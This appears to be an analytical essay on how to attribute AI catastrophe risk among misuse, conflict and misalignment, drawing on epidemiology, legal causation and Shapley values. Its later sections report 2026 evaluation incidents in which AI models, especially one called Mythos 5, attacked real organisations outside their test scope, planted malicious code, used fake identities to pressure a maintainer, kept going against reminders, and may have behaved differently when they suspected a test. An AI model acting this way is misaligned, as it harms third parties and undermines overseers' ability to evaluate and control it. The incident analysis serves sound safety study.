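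| Futures | Number | Disasters | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a serious conflict | 200 | 56 | 28% |
| Without one | 800 | 44 | 5.5% |
| **All** | **1,000** | **100** | **10%** |

The relative risk is 28/5.5, or about 5.1, and *p* is 0.2, which makes the fraction 45%. The first formula gives the same answer, since without conflict the risk would fall from 10% to 5.5%. Of the disasters, 56 happen during a conflict, but 11 of those would have happened without it. Multiplying 45% by the total risk of 10% gives conflict a route-level probability of 4.5%.

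No treaty is likely to abolish conflict. The *potential impact fraction* is the share of disasters that would be prevented if a cause were reduced by a realistic amount instead of eliminated. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* uses this measure to compare anti-smoking policies. If diplomacy halved the number of futures with a serious conflict, it would prevent 22.5 of the 100 disasters on average.

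### War as a risk factor

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord applies this kind of reasoning to existential risk. He distinguishes existential risks such as an asteroid impact, which could destroy humanity's long-term potential, from risk factors, which make such a catastrophe more likely. His main example of a risk factor is war between great powers.

In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), a podcast interview, Ord put the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six. He guessed that removing any chance of great-power war would cut that risk by about a tenth, or 1.7 percentage points, because states would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. Ord described the risk from asteroids as far below 1%, so preventing war could matter more than stopping asteroids even if no war would wipe out humanity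 directly.

Something can be both a risk and a risk factor. Ord put the direct existential risk from climate change at about 0.1%, and guessed that climate change adds between 0.1% and 1% as a risk factor. It does so by straining international relations and using up governments' capacity to solve other problems. Conflict also has both roles in the 100 disasters, since it causes ten alone and is necessary for 35 more.

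The forum post *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* questions whether the distinction means much. It points out that if war makes a catastrophe more likely, then learning of a catastrophe also makes it more likely that there was a war. This symmetry doesn't extend to the effects of removing a cause. In the war story, peace would have kept the untested system out of command, whereas a system with the right goals would not have ended the war.

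The size of a risk factor depends on how common it is as well as how dangerous it is. *The Precipice* describes a great-power war this decade as "almost unthinkable", and Ord has since written that Russia's invasion of Ukraine increased the danger. If a serious conflict occurred in 300 of the 1,000 futures instead of 200, and was just as dangerous whenever it occurred, its attributable fraction would rise from 45% to 55% without any change in AI.

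The but-for test also doesn't limit what can count as a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists oxygen in the air over England and Henry VIII's obesity among the conditions that were probably necessary for the defeat of the Spanish Armada. By the same reasoning, electricity would get credit for all 100 disasters. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the idea of a risk factor was dangerous for a related reason. Many worthwhile efforts lower some risk a little, so people could use the idea to justify work they already wanted to do.

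### The but-for count of the 100 disasters

The next table shows how many disasters in each group would not have happened if one route had been absent and the other two had stayed as they were.

| Routes involved | Disasters | Without misuse | Without conflict | Without misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse only | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict only | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Misalignment only | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
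| Misuse and conflict | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Misuse and misalignment | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict and misalignment | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| All three | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Disasters prevented** | **100** | **30** | **45** | **55** |

The but-for counts for the three routes are 30, 45 and 55, which give route-level probabilities of 3%, 4.5% and 5.5%. The counts add up to 130. This total includes 45 repeat entries, because the 25 disasters that needed two routes appear twice and the ten that needed all three appear three times. It leaves out the 15 disasters in which either cause was enough. A forecaster who looked only at the total would see the net effect of the repeats and omissions.

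### Why the fractions can add up to more than one

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman's model of component causes explains the double counting. In this model, a case of disease occurs only when a complete set of components is present. A case that needed smoking, a poor diet and a sedentary life could have been prevented by removing any one of them, so it counts towards the attributable fraction of all three.

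In real data, the fractions for the many risk factors for ischaemic heart disease add up to almost 270%, and those for lung cancer to 133%, according to *Estimating risk factor attributable burden*. Epidemiologists disagree about whether this is acceptable, as Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* notes. Rowe, Powell and Flanders (2004) see nothing wrong with it, since several factors can contribute to one case. The Canadian tobacco study presents it as good news, because health services have several chances to prevent a disease with several causes.

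Critics object that the sums are hard to interpret. Five risk factors for oesophageal cancer have fractions that add up to 115.8%, and *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* argues that this leaves no room for any other cause. The paper's method counts each part of the burden only once. It attributes 41.9% to the separate effects of smoking, tobacco chewing, alcohol, high body mass index and a diet low in fruit, about 32.7% to their combinations, and the remaining 25.4% to other factors.

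A common shortcut multiplies together the shares of cases that would be left after removing each factor alone. For the five cancer factors, this gives the same remainder, 25.4%. The shortcut assumes that the factors act independently, and it fails for the 100 disasters. Removing misuse, conflict or misalignment alone would leave 70%, 55% or 45% of the disasters, respectively. The product of these shares is 17%, but removing all three routes would leave no disasters.

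A sum can also be too high because of an arithmetical mistake. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example in which 20% of people have an exposure that doubles their risk of cancer, another 30% have one that triples it, and nobody has both, so no case has two causes. Levin's formula gives fractions of 16.7% and 37.5%, which add up to 54.2%, but the two exposures together account for only about 44.4% of cases. This happens because the relative risks compare each exposed group with people who have neither exposure, while using the formula this way treats everyone outside that group as having neither. Calculating directly how far the risk would fall without each exposure gives 11.1% and 33.3%, which add up to the correct total.

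It is also a mistake to subtract a route's fraction from 100% and credit only the remainder to other causes. Researchers have used fractions of about 25% for the main breast cancer risk factors to imply that 75% of the disease has no known cause, according to *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*. But many cases may have needed both a known factor and an unknown one. Likewise, some of the disasters in misalignment's 55% may also have needed another cause, so other causes could account for more than 45%.

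### When either cause was enough

The but-for test fails worst when a catastrophe is overdetermined. In the 15 disasters that combine misuse and misalignment, the epidemic and the power cuts were each enough to cause the catastrophe on their own, so under the test, neither counts as a cause.

Courts met this problem in cases where two fires merged and burned down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Each person who started a fire could argue that the house would have burned down anyway. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the law uniformly rejects the conclusion that neither fire was a cause. The Supreme Court didn't have to deal with the problem in Burrage's case, because there was no evidence that the heroin would have killed Banka by itself.

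One possible repair is to describe the harm in more detail. Without the epidemic, different people would have died on different days, so the epidemic was necessary for the exact disaster that happened. But almost anything that touches an event changes some detail of it, so the test would count almost anything that touches an event as one of its causes. A forecaster also wants to know whether a catastrophe would happen at all, and without the epidemic one still would have, though with different victims.

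Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, defends a different reply, the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition contributed to an outcome if it was necessary for the sufficiency of some set of conditions that actually existed and was sufficient for the outcome. Wright developed the test from work by the legal philosophers Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré. It applies to the merged fires as follows:

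1. List the conditions that were enough to destroy the house without the second fire: the first fire, oxygen, dry fuel along its path, no heavy rain, and a house still standing when it arrived.
2. Take the first fire off that list. The remaining conditions would not have destroyed the house, so the fire was necessary to the set and was a cause.
3. Do the same for the second fire, which was also a cause.

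The requirement that the conditions actually existed matters when one fire arrives before the other. If the first fire had burned the house down before the second arrived, the set of conditions containing the second fire would lack a standing house, so only the first fire would be a cause.

In the 15 AI disasters, the epidemic belongs to one sufficient set and the power cuts to another, so both routes count. If the epidemic had killed a tenth of humanity before the power failed, misuse alone would have caused the catastrophe, and the misaligned system would be like the fire that arrived too late. The but-for test would still credit neither route.

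The test also identifies causes that are too small to produce the harm alone. In a New York case from 1904, 26 mill owners discharged sewage into a creek, and the stench ruined a neighbour's property. No owner's share was sufficient or necessary for the harm. Suppose that any 20 of the discharges would have produced the stench, but no 19 would have. Each owner then belonged to some group of 20 whose discharges were just enough, so each was a cause. Kasirzadeh's catastrophes, in which many small harms from AI accumulate, might have the same structure. A but-for count could credit none of those harms with any disasters.

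Applied to the 100 disasters, NESS gives 45 / 45 / 70, the same as counting every contributor. It is a good test of whether a route took part, but it doesn't measure what a government would gain by closing that route. For the 15 disasters, the but-for answer of zero is correct if the government closes only one route. Police who stopped the terrorists would have done something worthwhile, but the catastrophe would still have happened.

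Real forecasts may contain few disasters of this kind. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that two independent one-in-a-hundred events coincide one time in 10,000, so disasters that need such a coincidence are rarely a large part of the total. In the 1,000 futures, misuse alone was enough in 25 and misalignment alone in 45. If these were independent, they would coincide in about one future, but the example has 15. For that to happen, a common condition, such as weak regulation of AI, would have to make both much more likely at the same time.

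### Causes that bring a disaster forward

Attributable fractions also miss some causes because of timing. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins distinguished two kinds of case in 1988, and *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* restates their definitions. In an *etiologic* case, the exposure was necessary for the disease to occur when it did. In an *excess* case, the disease would not have occurred by the end of the study without the exposure. Every excess case is etiologic, but an etiologic case is not an excess case if the disease would have occurred later in the study anyway.

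Standard methods estimate excess cases, so they generally understate the share of disease that a factor caused, by an unknown amount, according to *Causal models in epidemiology*. In the article's example, some workers who develop asthma from a workplace allergen might have developed it later anyway, and the usual formulas cannot detect that the allergen brought it forward. The count for Hurricane Maria has the same limitation. Someone whom the storm killed in October but who would otherwise have died of cancer in January adds nothing to the six-month excess.

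Suppose rivalry leads a state to deploy an AI system with an unintended goal in 2035, and that without the rivalry it would have deployed the same system in 2045. A forecast that ends in 2040 would credit conflict with the resulting disaster, while one that ends in 2050 would not. A ten-year delay could still be valuable, because engineers might find the flaw in the meantime. Forecasters who use but-for counts therefore have to state the end date, even when their estimate of total risk hardly depends on it.

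*Causal inference based on counterfactuals* warns against treating the attributable (or excess) fraction as the probability that an exposure caused a particular case. Misalignment's attributable fraction is 55%, but a disaster picked at random from the 100 has a 70% chance of being one that misalignment helped to cause.

### Removing one route after another

Philosophers who want to keep a counterfactual account of causation can also respond to overdetermination by testing whether the outcome would depend on one cause if the other were absent (Andreas and Guenther 2022). Without the terrorists, the 15 disasters would depend on the misaligned system.

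Epidemiologists have a numerical version of this idea. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, define a factor's sequential attributable fraction as the further drop in disease from removing it after certain other factors have already been removed, divided by the original amount of disease. If the factor is removed first, this is its ordinary attributable fraction.

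The order of removal can greatly change how many disasters each removal prevents. If a government removed misalignment first, it would prevent 55 of the 100 disasters, and removing misuse next would prevent another 35. Those 35 are the ten caused by misuse alone, the ten that also needed conflict, and the 15 that, with misalignment gone, only the epidemic could still cause. If it removed misuse first, it would prevent 30 disasters, and removing misalignment would then prevent 60. Both orders prevent 90 disasters. Ferguson and colleagues show that the order never affects the total, which depends only on which factors are gone at the end.

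With three routes there are six orders, and each one prevents all 100 disasters.

| Order of removal | Misuse / conflict / misalignment |
|---|---|
| Misuse, conflict, misalignment | 30 / 25 / 45 |
| Misuse, misalignment, conflict | 30 / 10 / 60 |
| Conflict, misuse, misalignment | 10 / 45 / 45 |
| Conflict, misalignment, misuse | 25 / 45 / 30 |
| Misalignment, misuse, conflict | 35 / 10 / 55 |
| Misalignment, conflict, misuse | 25 / 20 / 55 |

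Removing misuse prevents only ten disasters if conflict is the only route already removed, because the wars that provoked commanders are gone and the misaligned system would still cause the 15 overdetermined disasters. It prevents 35 if misalignment is the only route already removed. The value of a policy against misuse therefore depends heavily on what other policies have already achieved.

One way to divide the joint fraction is in the order the causes take effect, as Mason and Tu (2008) propose in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*. In the war story that order is conflict, misuse, misalignment, which gives 10 / 45 / 45. The order suits that story but not the 15 disasters with two unrelated causes, which it assigns to misalignment only because misalignment comes last.

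### Averaging over every order

A forecaster with no good reason to prefer one order can average all six. For misuse the average is (30 + 30 + 10 + 25 + 35 + 25) / 6, or 25.8. The same calculation gives 25.8 for conflict and 48.3 for misalignment, and the three add up to 100 before rounding. Ferguson and colleagues call these average attributable fractions. In game theory they are Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way for partners to divide what they earn together.

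The general formula for route *i*, when there are *n* routes, is

share of *i* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

*S* stands for any group of the other routes, including the empty group, |*S*| is the number of routes in it, and *v*(*S*) is the number of disasters that removing *S* would prevent. With three routes, the fraction in front is 1/3 when route *i* goes first or last and 1/6 for each of the two ways it can go second. For misuse, the sum is 30/3 + 10/6 + 35/6 + 25/3, which is again 25.8.

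Shapley proved that no other division satisfies four conditions together:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Routes that play interchangeable parts get equal shares.
- A route that never makes a difference gets nothing.
- The shares for two sets of disasters combined equal the sum of the shares for each set.

These conditions give Shapley shares a justification that a fixed weight of one half lacks.

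In the 100 disasters, the Shapley shares are the same as the equal-weight figures. When a disaster needed all of its routes, removing the first one prevents it, and each route is equally likely to be removed first. When any one route was enough, the disaster is prevented only once the last route is removed, and each is equally likely to be last. Every route in a disaster therefore gets the same share in both cases.

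The methods give different results when routes play different roles. For example, during a war, a commander might be about to release a pathogen while a badly tested AI system is about to escape control. Either event would cause a catastrophe, and neither would have happened in peacetime. The disaster requires conflict and at least one of misuse and misalignment. The three routes can be removed in six orders, and in each order the credit goes to the route whose removal prevents the disaster. Conflict gets the credit in the four orders where it is removed first or second. In the two orders where conflict is removed last, the credit goes to whichever route is removed second. Conflict's share is therefore 2/3, and misuse and misalignment get 1/6 each.

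Equal weights would give each route a third of that disaster, and the but-for test would give all of it to conflict. If the ten disasters with all three routes had this structure, the Shapley shares for the 100 disasters would change to 24.2 / 29.2 / 46.7 and the but-for count to 20 / 45 / 45. The equal-weight figures would not change because, unlike Shapley shares, they don't depend on what each cause added.

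These shares also have drawbacks. In the original example, misuse and conflict have identical shares of 25.8, although removing conflict alone would prevent 45 disasters and removing misuse alone would prevent 30. As with equal weights, conflict's share rises if forecasters split it into a race and a war that were both necessary. The but-for count for conflict stays at 45, as long as removing conflict means removing both the race and the war.

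The number of possible removal orders also grows quickly as risks are added. Ferguson and colleagues analysed ten risk factors for stroke using data from 32 countries. Ten factors can be removed in more than 3.6 million orders, so the study averages over a random sample of orders and recommends using at least 1,000. A forecaster could do the same with the 24 risks in the survey by Saeri and colleagues, but estimating how much risk remained after each removal would be harder.

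### The world without the route

But-for counts and Shapley shares both depend on what would have happened with some causes removed, which nobody can observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case in which a crewman fell from a tug that lacked a life preserver and drowned. To decide whether the missing life preserver caused his death, a court has to guess whether somebody would have thought of it, thrown it in time and thrown it far enough.

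Crediting a route this way also requires deciding what replaces the missing cause. "Without conflict" could mean that rival states sign a treaty and inspect each other's laboratories, that they lose interest in fighting, or that one of them has conquered the rest. A conqueror with no rivals would have less reason to deploy untested systems, but might find it easier to use AI against its own subjects. The figure of 45 disasters for conflict assumes that the other causes stay the same, but under a conqueror they would probably change.

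Removing one route may change the odds of another, even when the removal is easy to describe. Ferguson and colleagues use the example of diet, which affects both blood pressure and stroke. When people's diets improve, fewer strokes remain for blood pressure treatment to prevent, and fewer people have high blood pressure. Calculations usually account for only the first effect, which can bias the sequential fractions considerably. When Ferguson and colleagues modelled both effects using the stroke data, the average fractions seemed less sensitive to this omission, because errors in different removal orders partly cancelled out.

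Solving misalignment could also add disasters through misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* argues that some alignment techniques plausibly make AI systems more obedient to malicious users. If solving misalignment prevented the 55 disasters in the count but caused 12 new ones, the net reduction would be 43, and misalignment's route-level probability would fall from 5.5% to 4.3%, below conflict's 4.5%.

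Puerto Rico's statisticians could use years of death records to estimate how many people would have died without the hurricane. Forecasters have no record of AI catastrophes, in wartime or in peacetime, so they have to imagine both the current risk and the risk without the route. They can at least state what they assume would replace the route. The meaning of a 4.5% figure for conflict depends on whether the alternative is a working treaty or a world with a single ruler, and readers can't tell which unless the forecaster says so.

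## Where the causal chain begins, and whether classifiers agree

The first-cause rule works only if people agree where a chain of events starts, and the last-step rule works only if they agree on the order of its steps. Both facts are already settled for the 100 disasters. Real chains have no marked beginning, and two careful people can read the same evidence and choose different starting points.

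### Tracing a disaster back to competition

The certificate for the war story starts with generals who are losing a war. But the war had causes too, and the army had an AI system to put in command because someone had rushed to build one. A forecaster could trace almost any AI disaster a few steps further back to a race between companies or states.

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argues for looking further back in the causal chain. Analysts at the time mostly sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. The paper objects that both categories tend to cover only the last step in the chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that malfunctioned, and that policy then concentrates on that step even though there were earlier chances to intervene. It proposes adding a structural perspective, which examines how a technology changes the circumstances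 in which people make decisions, and how those circumstances affect the technology.

One example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent interpretation this helped to start and widen the war. Historians still debate how much the timetables mattered. If the interpretation is right, the railways contributed to a catastrophe although nobody misused them and they ran as designed. AI might similarly weaken nuclear deterrence by helping states to find missiles and submarines that used to be safely hidden. In a crisis, each side would then feel pressure to strike first, and the war that followed might be fought without any AI systems.

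Competition can also help cause what looks like a technical accident. After an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators had blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

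This crash is a technical failure if the chain starts with the car, a reckless decision if it starts with the engineers, and a result of competition if it starts with the market. Causes further back in the chain apply to more crashes but explain less about this one. Market pressure presumably affected every company developing such cars, so it can't by itself explain why this car hit someone.

The best reason for starting with the structure is counterfactual. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that the misuse and accident perspectives each imagine changing one person, such as a malicious user or a careless engineer, and argue that in many situations this would leave the risk about the same. They compare it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving. If one company declined to release an untested AI system, a rival might release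 a similar one a few months later. By the but-for test, the race would then have caused the disaster, and the first company's decision would not have.

That argument depends on whether a rival would have stepped in, which is plausible when five companies are at about the same level and much less so when one is years ahead. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also want the structural perspective to complement the other two, but a first-cause rule prevents this by attributing the whole disaster to the earliest cause.

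Where forecasters begin the causal chain can greatly change how they classify the 100 disasters. Suppose two forecasters both count a race between developers as conflict. One decides that a race lay behind 20 of the 30 disasters with misalignment alone, because without it the developers would have tested for longer and found the unintended goal. The other sees such a race behind all 100.

| Rule | No race traced | Race behind 20 of the misalignment-only disasters | Race behind all 100 |
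|---|---|---|---|
| First cause | 25 / 45 / 30 | 25 / 65 / 10 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Last step | 20 / 10 / 70 | 20 / 10 / 70 | 20 / 10 / 70 |
| Every contributor | 45 / 45 / 70 | 45 / 65 / 70 | 45 / 100 / 70 |
| But-for count | 30 / 45 / 55 | 30 / 65 / 55 | 30 / 100 / 55 |

Tracing the causes back to the race doesn't affect the last-step figures. In the contributor and but-for counts, it raises the figure for conflict and doesn't change the other two. Under the first-cause rule, each disaster added to conflict is taken from another route, and a forecaster who traces far enough back ends up assigning every disaster to a single route.

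These results also depend on whether a race between companies counts as conflict. The definition covers "hostile rivalry between states or groups", and two firms that compete for customers are not clearly hostile. If the race doesn't count, it belongs to none of the three routes, and the forecaster has to trace the disaster back only as far as the misaligned system or leave it out.

### How medicine ends the search

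Doctors could trace deaths back indefinitely too. A man who died of a perforated ulcer might have taken strong painkillers for years for a back injury, which he got in a job he took because he was poor, but his death certificate starts with the ulcer.

The ICD ends the search for earlier causes mainly by limiting what can serve as an underlying cause. Coders may choose diseases, injuries and external events such as falls, assaults and acts of war. The ICD also has codes for circumstances such as extreme poverty, but its instructions don't allow them as underlying causes. The chain also has to run through one person's body or through an event that injured that person. For example, coders can choose a collision with a bus, but not the timetable that made the driver hurry.

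Poverty can still kill people, and epidemiologists study its effects by comparing the death rates of richer and poorer groups, without deciding what caused any single death. Medicine uses death certificates for events in one person's life and population studies for the conditions behind them. AI forecasters could similarly assign each disaster to a route according to its events and estimate the effect of a race separately, as Ord did with great-power war by treating it as a risk factor.

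### A list of permitted starting points for AI

A list for AI could be limited to events that someone could have dated and recorded, such as the outbreak of a war, an attack, an order, the release of a system or the cancellation of a planned test. Ongoing conditions such as competition, weak regulation and unprotected power grids would go in Part 2 of the certificate.

With such a list, the Uber crash would start when the engineers turned off the brake. The war story would still start with conflict, because the outbreak of a war is an event. The 20 disasters that the first forecaster moved to conflict would move back to misalignment, unless a race had led to a specific act, such as an order to cancel testing after a rival's product launch. The first-cause figures would then depend on which acts the forecaster imagined, which readers could check against the written scenarios.

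The list would work less well for arms races. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from the speed of their machines. If the adversaries reason the same way, each side's deployment is a response to what it expects from the other, and neither deployment begins the causal chain. The list would need a convention for such cases, perhaps that any chain starting with a response to a rival's military move counts as conflict, whoever moved first.

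It would also fail for the slowly accumulating harms that Kasirzadeh describes, which have no starting event. If AI made nuclear forces easier to find and a war followed, the list would correctly put the war under conflict, but AI's role would appear only in Part 2.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that collective norms on AI require a common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the lines, technical means of monitoring those lines and political means of punishing those who cross them. Forecasters who want a shared list need only the first two, because nobody has to inspect a laboratory or impose sanctions when a forecaster uses a different list and says so.

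Agreeing on the lines would still be hard, because the choice affects who looks responsible. A company would probably prefer disasters to start with malicious users, or with a race that no single firm could stop, rather than with its own decision to release a system. A government would prefer them to start with another government. Medicine has the World Health Assembly to settle such questions. For AI, the organisers of a survey could start by printing a list in their questionnaire. The government-commissioned report by Bengio and colleagues could later adopt one without a treaty.

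### How often death certificates are wrong

Even a good list is of little use if people apply it differently. In medicine, pathologists can measure this by checking a doctor's account of a death against an autopsy, and statistical offices can do so by having several coders work on the same death certificates.

*Changes in Rates of Autopsy-Detected Diagnostic Errors Over Time* (Shojania, Burton and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 53 series of autopsies. A major error meant that doctors had missed a principal disease or the primary cause of death. Among the series that reported such errors, the median rate was 23.5%, with a range of 4.1% to 49.8%. Doctors tend to request autopsies for puzzling deaths, which inflates these rates. Adjusting for this, the review estimated that an American hospital would find major errors in 8.4% of autopsies if it autopsied every patient who died, and in 24.4% at the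 usual autopsy rate of about 5%.

Roulson, Benbow and Hasleton (2005) were more pessimistic. In their meta-analysis, *Discrepancies between clinical and autopsy diagnosis and the value of post mortem histology*, they concluded that at least a third of death certificates are likely to be incorrect, with little improvement since the 1960s. Some of these errors would not change a broad table of causes, since a doctor who confuses two kinds of heart disease still puts the death in the right group. Similarly, AI forecasters choosing among only three routes could get many details wrong and still choose the right one.

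Coders disagree even when they read the same death certificate. Harteloh, de Bruin and Kardaun (2010), in *The reliability of cause-of-death coding in The Netherlands*, had four coders classify 10,833 certificates from May 2005. All four chose the same underlying cause for 78% of them. Individual coders repeated their own choices only 89% of the time on average. Reliability was above 90% for cancers and heart attacks but below 70% for chronic conditions such as diabetes and renal insufficiency, which often accompany other diseases.

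Disasters with a single route are like the cancer deaths, and mixed disasters are like the diabetes deaths. The Dutch coders also had training and written rules, which AI forecasters lack. Kauk's language models had only four causes to choose from, yet they gave the same answer in all five runs in only 72% of cases, and different people could agree less often.

### Two verdicts on the same security tests

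A series of incidents in 2026 shows how classification works on real AI events with several causes. The incidents were far smaller than a catastrophe, but investigators had complete records of what the AI systems did, which they could not expect after a disaster.

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models were taking a common kind of security test, in which they had to retrieve hidden information from an invented target. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests.

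Anthropic's July account named several causes besides that misconfiguration. The instructions set no limits on where the models could search. Nobody monitored the tests as they ran. And the models mostly took the real systems they reached for part of the exercise, which Anthropic called arguably reasonable, given what they had been told. The company said that many factors had contributed, but described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs a test.)

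In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement, saying it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. Its new assessment, which also covered a fourth incident, identified two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which had published malicious code in a public software library. Outside systems installed the code, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database.

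The change followed a set of experiments. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning had clearly treated about 1% of them that way. The researchers also replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the target was real. The model became more likely to write that the target might be real, but its actions did not change significantly.

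The instructions mattered too. In other replays, researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% |
| Immediately before the next action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |

A clear instruction at the right moment would probably have ended the run, so its absence was close to a but-for cause. But a model that drops an instruction after three turns of its own activity also has a fault. Anthropic also said in September that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. The misconfiguration was therefore a necessary cause in both accounts, but between July and September the view of the model's conduct changed from an understandable mistake to misalignment.

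Different attribution rules would classify the Mythos 5 incident in different ways.

| Rule | Cause selected | Route |
|---|---|---|
| First cause, with misalignment dated from the first harmful act | The open internet connection | None |
| First cause, with misalignment dated from training | The model's tendencies | Misalignment |
| Last step | The model's actions | Misalignment |
| Every contributor | Connection, instructions, monitoring and model | Misalignment, with three causes outside the routes |

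Nobody meant to harm the organisations, so misuse doesn't apply, and neither does conflict. A misconfigured test is closest to what Shah and colleagues call a mistake, a category the three routes leave out. If a real catastrophe began this way, a forecaster who used the first-cause rule and dated misalignment from the first harmful act would count it in the total but not under any of the three routes.

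### When the testers left the internet open on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had a similar incident in the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 attempts at security challenges. In ten of those attempts, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

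Here the internet connection was not an accident. AISI had enabled it to measure what the models could do, and had switched off the developers' safeguards for the same reason. AISI listed four groups of contributing factors and did not rank them:

- The model pursued its goal persistently.
- The task was hard, and in some runs faulty instructions led the model to believe that it had no permitted solution.
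- Internet access was open, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.
- Nobody had specifically told the model not to use the internet in this way or to deceive people.

AISI added that the faulty instructions did not fully explain the behaviour, because the model sometimes acted the same way when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

In October, AISI (2026) examined "an additional dimension", the part that alignment failures had played. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) state at the start of the full investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, that it deals only with alignment. They found that the model engaged in what they call motivated reasoning, and that its answers often contradicted its actions. For example, they edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or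 stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16, the model continued the attack in every replay, although when asked separately it usually said that this would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 replays.

This investigation and the August report don't contradict each other, though someone who read only the first might conclude that misalignment was the main cause, and someone who read only the second might blame the test design. Järviniemi and colleagues repeat that better isolation and monitoring are essential, and the August report puts the model's persistence first on its list. The emphasis differs because AISI's staff asked a different question each time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also concentrates on alignment, but notes that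 AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and that the safeguards were off.

The August report's figures allow a rough but-for calculation. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and the other six models did so in one of their 79 runs (1.3%). At the other models' rate, Mythos 5 would have had about 0.5 bad runs instead of nine, so about 85% of the ten bad runs would not have happened. Cutting the internet connection would have prevented all ten. The two fractions add up to 185% because most of the bad runs needed both causes. The 85% is uncertain because the sample is small and the models may not have faced the same mixture of tasks.

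The answer also depends on which model replaces Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of its attempts, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 in none. At these rates, replacing Mythos 5 with GPT-6 Astra would prevent a little under half of its attacks, and replacing it with Opus 5.5 would prevent all of them. But the rates are hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated. The newer Anthropic models often suspected that they were taking an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say whether these models are better aligned or only better at recognising tests.

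### How far the investigators agreed

Both organisations described what Mythos 5 did wrong in much the same way, one as "motivated reasoning" and the other as "biased reasoning". Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently, because the teams shared transcripts and discussed their findings along the way. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has also agreed to review Anthropic's incidents, and AISI is sharing its transcripts with METR, which should provide a more independent reading.

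The details were harder to classify. Järviniemi and colleagues tried to sort the reasons models gave for not completing an attack into two groups, one for harm or lack of permission and one for practical obstacles. Many transcripts mixed the two, and some were hard to interpret, so the researchers call the results indicative. Anthropic had AI models grade most of the material and could not check every grade by hand. It trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate.

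The investigators also faced the regress, because if the model's tendencies caused the incidents, something caused those tendencies. Anthropic searched its training records and found no single root cause. It suspects that flawed training tasks, which rewarded shortcuts, explain much of why some models try to leave a sealed test environment more often than others. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect training that favours completing tasks, but describe their evidence as relatively indirect.

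A structural account would start the chain earlier still. AISI says it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Anyone who thinks competition sets the pace of those advances could start the chain with that competition. Classifiers who use the same records and agree on the facts could therefore place the start of the incident in training, in the design of the test or in a race between companies.

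### Millions of deaths and at most one catastrophe

Death statistics can be fairly accurate despite many individual errors because they cover so many deaths. If some coders wrongly record cancer deaths as heart disease and others do the reverse, the mistakes partly cancel out. Statisticians can also check a sample against autopsies, and recode old certificates to measure the effect of a new rule.

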